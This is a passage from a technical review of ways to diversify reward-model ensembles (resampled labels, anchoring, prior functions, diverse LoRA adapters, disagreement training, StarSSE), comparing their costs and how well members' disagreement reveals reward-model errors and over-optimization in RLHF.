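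In a second experiment, they combined existing networks into more than 1,000 ensembles of four. When the members were equally accurate, mixing architectures gave slightly better results than repeating one. Choosing more accurate networks helped far more, although those networks agreed with each other more. A larger model may therefore improve accuracy more than a more varied ensemble would. That doesn't help someone who needs to know which scores to distrust, because the members of the best ensembles in this experiment disagreed very little.

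### Different data for each member

Training each member on different labelled examples is the oldest way to make them diverse. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks on 200 examples of their square wave and withheld a different 40 from each. The networks' average prediction was about as accurate as when every network used all 200. In other set-ups, withholding data sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and they could not say when to expect a benefit. Nam and Lee cite two later studies in which bootstrap sampling gave deep ensembles no advantage over different random seeds. Gleave and Irving found that bootstrap sampling only slightly affected the correlation between disagreement and error.

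Varying the labels is still worthwhile because members trained on the same labels share any error caused by quirks of that sample, such as a few odd judgments about legal questions. When members train on separate subsets, these errors differ between them and show up as disagreement.

Suppose this sampling error has a variance of 0.01 for a reward model trained on all the labels, and that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of labels. If five members each train on a separate fifth of the labels, each has a variance of 0.05. Averaging their outputs reduces the variance to 0.01, so the ensemble is as accurate as one model trained on everything, and the members' disagreement now reflects the sampling error. In practice, a network trained on a fifth of the labels may also learn worse features, which averaging would not fix.

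Training members on separate subsets of the labels does not address errors from the backbone or from a bias that runs through all the labels. Gleave and Irving found only a small gain from resampling, as we would expect if chance in which labels were sampled caused only a little of the error that their ensembles missed.

Training each member on labels from a different group of labelers could expose a bias that random subsets hide. If some labelers favor long summaries and others don't, every random subset contains the same mixture, so all members learn the same moderate preference for length. Members trained on separate groups would disagree when the longer summary is less accurate.

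Disagreement between members trained on different groups of labelers reflects a difference between people, so it is aleatoric. An acquisition rule based on it would keep selecting the same kind of pair, because more labels would not remove the disagreement. If all the labelers favor length, dividing them into groups will not reveal that bias.

### Different starting points

A head ensemble can stay diverse if a penalty keeps each head near its random starting point. In *RewardUQ*, the penalty for head k is

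(λ / d) × ‖θ_k − θ_k,start‖²

Here θ_k contains the head's d weights, θ_k,start contains their random initial values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty, called anchoring, pulls each head towards its own random initial values, whereas an ordinary penalty on large weights pulls every head towards zero.

Osband and colleagues show that anchoring can give exactly the right uncertainty in a linear model with normally distributed noise. Each member trains on labels with fresh random noise added, and its anchor is a random draw from the prior, the distribution assumed for the weights before any data arrive. The trained members are then random draws from the correct Bayesian distribution.

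A model with a single weight shows why members need both random anchors and added label noise. Let the prior variance and the noise variance both be 1, and let each of n labels measure the weight directly. A member's trained weight is then the average of its n noisy labels and its anchor. The variance across members is 1/(n + 1), which is 1 with no labels, 0.2 with 4 and 0.01 with 99. If all members use the same labels without added noise, they agree far too closely, with a variance of only 1/(n + 1)², or 0.04 with 4 labels and 0.0001 with 99.

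In practice, bootstrap sampling can replace the added noise. Neither *RewardUQ* nor Gleave and Irving used both sources of spread, anchoring and varied labels. *RewardUQ* anchored its heads but trained them all on the same labels. Gleave and Irving varied the labels but started every member from the same backbone, with no anchors.

The penalty in *RewardUQ* has another weakness, which it shares with dropout. The preference loss is an average over the training pairs, so duplicating the data would not change the spread of fully trained heads. For the spread to shrink properly as labels accumulate, λ would have to fall in inverse proportion to the number of pairs.

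Osband and colleagues' own proposal replaces the anchor with a second network, called a prior function, whose random weights never change. Each member's prediction is

f_k(x) + p_k(x)

where f_k is the network being trained and p_k is the fixed random one. On familiar inputs, f_k learns to compensate for p_k, so the members agree. On unfamiliar inputs it has had no chance to do so, and the random functions keep the predictions apart.

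Bootstrap sampling alone can't ensure that the members disagree on inputs unlike their training data. Osband and colleagues give the example of an agent that has never received a reward. Every resample of its experience contains only zeros, so all the networks may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in places the agent has never visited. Similarly, if no training pair contains a dangerous medical recommendation, no resample of the pairs will contain one.

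In their reinforcement learning tests, prior functions worked significantly better than anchoring. They suggest that a sensible prior is easier to express through a network's output than through its huge number of weights. Initial weights also affect how well a network trains, so a good anchor may be a bad starting point. A separate prior function avoids this conflict.

Asghari and colleagues used the same design for the 100 heads in their study of label selection. But because the heads share a backbone, prior functions can make them disagree about a dangerous recommendation only if the backbone's features represent the danger.

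### Different adapter weights

Anchoring has less effect on a LoRA ensemble. Each adapter adds the product of two small matrices, BA, to a weight matrix of the backbone. Training usually begins with random values in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and every member starts with the same backbone. The members' scores differ at first only because their final layers are randomly initialized. A penalty that keeps each adapter near its start therefore keeps all the members near the same pretrained model.

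In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to make the adapters differ more from one another during training. They stacked the A matrices of all the members into one tall matrix and rewarded a large nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. They divided it by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so that simply scaling up the weights would not increase the ratio.

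In the simplest case, there are two adapters, and each has an A matrix with a single row of length 1. If the rows are parallel, the stacked matrix has singular values of √2 and 0, so its nuclear norm is 1.41. If they are at right angles, both singular values are 1 and the nuclear norm is 2. The Frobenius norm is 1.41 in both cases, so the ratio of the nuclear norm to the Frobenius norm rises from 1 to 1.41 as the angle between the rows increases from 0 to 90 degrees.

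Random rows in a large network are already almost at right angles. In 1,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.03, which gives a nuclear norm of 1.9998 out of a possible 2. The extra term can stop the adapters from becoming aligned during training, but it can do little to increase their differences at the start.

Adapters with different weights can also produce similar scores. Suppose one adapter responds to the number of words in a summary and another to the number of sentences. The rows of their A matrices are at right angles, so the nuclear norm is as large as possible. But summaries with more words usually have more sentences, so both members give longer summaries higher scores and agree on nearly every pair. Conversely, two adapters with identical A matrices can give opposite scores if their B matrices have opposite signs, but the diversity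 term does not depend on B.

The rest of the loss, as published, fits the average of the members' scores to the labels rather than fitting each member separately. Margins of 4 and −2 on a training pair therefore have the same loss as margins of 1 and 1, much as in negative correlation learning with its penalty multiplied by 1. If the members were linear heads on the same frozen features, each label would change every head's weights by the same amount, so the differences between heads would stay at their initial random values however many labels were used. The differences between adapters can change, but nothing in this loss makes the adapters agree on pairs that people have already judged.

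Zhai and colleagues tested five-member ensembles on two datasets. With a small OPT model on Reddit summaries, accuracy was 69.4% for a single fully fine-tuned model and 69.7% for a LoRA ensemble, with or without the diversity term. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on chatbot replies, accuracy was 68.5% for the single model, 71.0% for the ensemble without the diversity term and 72.0% for the ensemble with it.

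The calibration results are hard to interpret. Calibration error was 0.515 for the single Llama model, 0.496 for the plain ensemble and 0.485 for the diverse one, whereas a model that gave every pair a probability of 0.5 and was right 70% of the time would have an error of 0.20. The figures also depend on a rescaling that sets the largest margin in the test set to 99% confidence, so small differences between them are weak evidence.

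Zhai and colleagues also trained a language model against each ensemble and tracked the uncertainty as the language model moved away from its starting point. The plain ensemble's uncertainty rose quickly at first and then no longer distinguished good responses from over-optimized ones. The diverse ensemble's uncertainty rose gradually throughout. A gradual rise is useful in a warning signal, but distance from the starting point isn't the same as error. The two ensembles also scored responses from different language models.

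In the strongest result, over-optimization disappeared on the summary task when the researchers penalized uncertainty by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the diverse ensemble's average score. Over-optimization was still significant when the language model trained on the average alone. As in the study by Coste and colleagues, a larger reward model both labeled the training pairs for this task and judged the results, so the test had no human label noise. The final comparison is with a single fully fine-tuned reward model, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the diversity term.

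### Training members to disagree on unlabeled text

A more direct approach is to reward members for making different predictions rather than for having different weights. DivDis and D-BAT do this for classifiers. They train all members to fit the labeled data, while also training them on a pool of unlabeled inputs with a loss that favors disagreement.

D-BAT trains the members one after another. For a yes-or-no question, the extra loss on an unlabeled input is

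−ln(p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two members' probabilities, and the expression in the outer brackets is the chance that answers drawn from the two would differ. If both members give 0.9, the loss is 1.71. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, it falls to 0.20. DivDis trains several heads together and minimizes the mutual information between their predictions, so it asks for independent answers rather than opposite ones. A small number of extra labels then shows which head to use.

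Training members to disagree on unlabeled data could produce diversity that different random seeds often can't. Suppose that in every labeled pair the longer summary is also the more accurate one. Rewarding length and rewarding accuracy fit these labels equally well, and if length is easier to learn, every ordinary member may learn to reward length. If the unlabeled pool includes long, inaccurate summaries, training a second member to disagree with the first on them could lead it to reward accuracy instead. The two would then disagree on the pairs where a label would be most useful.

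The choice of unlabeled pairs matters. If one response is a good summary and the other is gibberish, nearly everyone prefers the summary, so a member that must disagree has to score the gibberish higher. Abe and colleagues found the same harm with confident classifiers on labeled data. A preference also has only two possible answers, so when two members disagree on a pair, any third member must agree with one of them.

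In their review of earlier work, Abe and colleagues found no consistent benefit from methods that encourage different predictions, except with small networks or extra training data. They list D-BAT among the methods that helped small networks. For reward models, unlabeled pairs are easy to get because a language model can write as many as needed. It is harder to assemble a pool of pairs in which the competing rules give different answers but most of the forced disagreement is still reasonable. If the labels favor length, the members must fit that preference before they can disagree about anything else.

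### Different training paths

Members can also take different routes from the pretrained weights. Snapshot ensembling fine-tunes one model and saves a copy, then repeats a cycle of raising the learning rate to move the weights elsewhere, lowering it again and saving another copy, until there are enough members. Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that test accuracy fell with each cycle, even when training accuracy rose or stayed at its maximum. The models were moving away from the pretrained weights and overfitting the new task.

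Their alternative, StarSSE, fine-tunes one model in the usual way and then trains every other member from that model, each with its own cycle of high and low learning rates. Because these members all start from the same model, they don't drift further from it with each cycle. The table compares ensembles of five image classifiers on photographs of 100 kinds of objects (CIFAR-100), 10 kinds of objects (CIFAR-10) and 397 kinds of scenes (SUN-397).

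| Pretraining | Task | Ordinary fine-tuning, one backbone | StarSSE, one backbone | Separate backbones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | CIFAR-100 | 85.65% | 86.30% | 86.82% |
| With labels | CIFAR-10 | 97.52% | 97.39% | 97.69% |
| With labels | SUN-397 | 62.23% | 64.20% | 64.65% |
| Without labels | CIFAR-100 | 87.33% | 87.63% | 88.10% |
| Without labels | CIFAR-10 | 97.97% | 98.06% | 98.14% |
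| Without labels | SUN-397 | 65.77% | 66.37% | 67.04% |

StarSSE closed between 39% and 81% of the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and separate backbones in five of the six comparisons, and did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning in the sixth. With higher learning rates and longer cycles, the models left the pretrained basin and lost much of the benefit of pretraining, and the ensemble also became worse.

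The gains also did not carry over to unfamiliar images. On a version of CIFAR-100 corrupted with effects such as random noise and heavy compression, the best StarSSE ensembles did worse than ordinary ensembles from one backbone. That is discouraging for uncertainty estimates, which matter most on inputs unlike the training data. Averaging the weights of the StarSSE members gave the best accuracy on the corrupted images, but it produces a single model, leaving no disagreement between members to measure.

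In *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024), Lion, Noci and colleagues asked whether a single basin contains enough variety for a good ensemble. They used image classifiers without pretraining, so that separately trained members would land in different basins. To keep members in one basin, they trained one network briefly and then continued training five copies of it, each with the examples in a different order.

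On CIFAR-100, single networks averaged 73.4% accuracy. An ensemble of five networks from one basin reached 75.9%, and an ensemble of five from separate basins reached 78.2%, so ensembling within one basin gave only slightly more than half of the gain. On a harder set of small photographs, the corresponding accuracies were 55.4%, 59.8% and 62.9%.

Lion and colleagues then used distillation to train the members in one basin to imitate the members of the separately trained ensemble. This significantly narrowed the gap in accuracy while the members stayed connected. A single basin can therefore contain networks that differ in useful ways, but ordinary training seldom finds them.

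If the same is true of pretrained language models, a fine-tune ensemble could imitate some of the useful disagreement of a pretrain ensemble. Distillation would still require separately pretraining the models being imitated. It could reduce storage if each member were an adapter on one backbone, although an adapter may have too few weights to imitate a whole reward model.

### Costs and tests

The methods differ greatly in the computing resources they need, and most of their tests did not measure whether disagreement between members can be used to find errors. In the table, K is the number of members.

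| Method | Training | Memory | Scoring a response | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled labels, full fine-tuning | K fine-tuning runs | K full models | K full passes | Rank correlation between disagreement and error (Gleave and Irving) |
| Anchored heads in *RewardUQ* | K small heads | One backbone and K heads, plus the starting weights during training | One backbone pass | Accuracy, confident mistakes and calibration |
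| Prior functions of Osband and colleagues | K networks, with no training for the random parts | Up to twice as many networks | Both networks for each member | Performance in reinforcement learning |
| Diverse adapters of Zhai and colleagues | K adapters, plus extra time to compute the nuclear norm | One backbone and K adapters (1.25% to 4.53% of parameters trained) | K passes with different adapters | Accuracy, calibration, change in uncertainty during training, and final quality |
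| StarSSE | One fine-tuning run and K − 1 further runs | K full models | K full passes | Accuracy, including on corrupted images |
| Distillation within one basin | A separately trained ensemble, then K more models | K full models after distillation | K full passes | Accuracy and connectivity |
| Random rounding by Nam and Lee | None after the first model | K low-precision copies | K passes | Loss, accuracy and calibration |

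Six randomly rounded copies of a model at 5 bits per weight take up slightly less memory than one 32-bit model. For reward models, heads with prior functions also need few extra resources, as other head ensembles do. DivDis can also use several heads on one backbone, whereas D-BAT needs a separate training run for each new member. Both methods need a pool of unlabeled pairs.

Only resampling has been tested against the error on individual preference pairs. The evidence for diverse adapters is indirect: Zhai and colleagues found that subtracting the adapters' disagreement from the reward improved the language model's final responses. The results for StarSSE and distillation concern only the accuracy of image classifiers, not where their members disagree.
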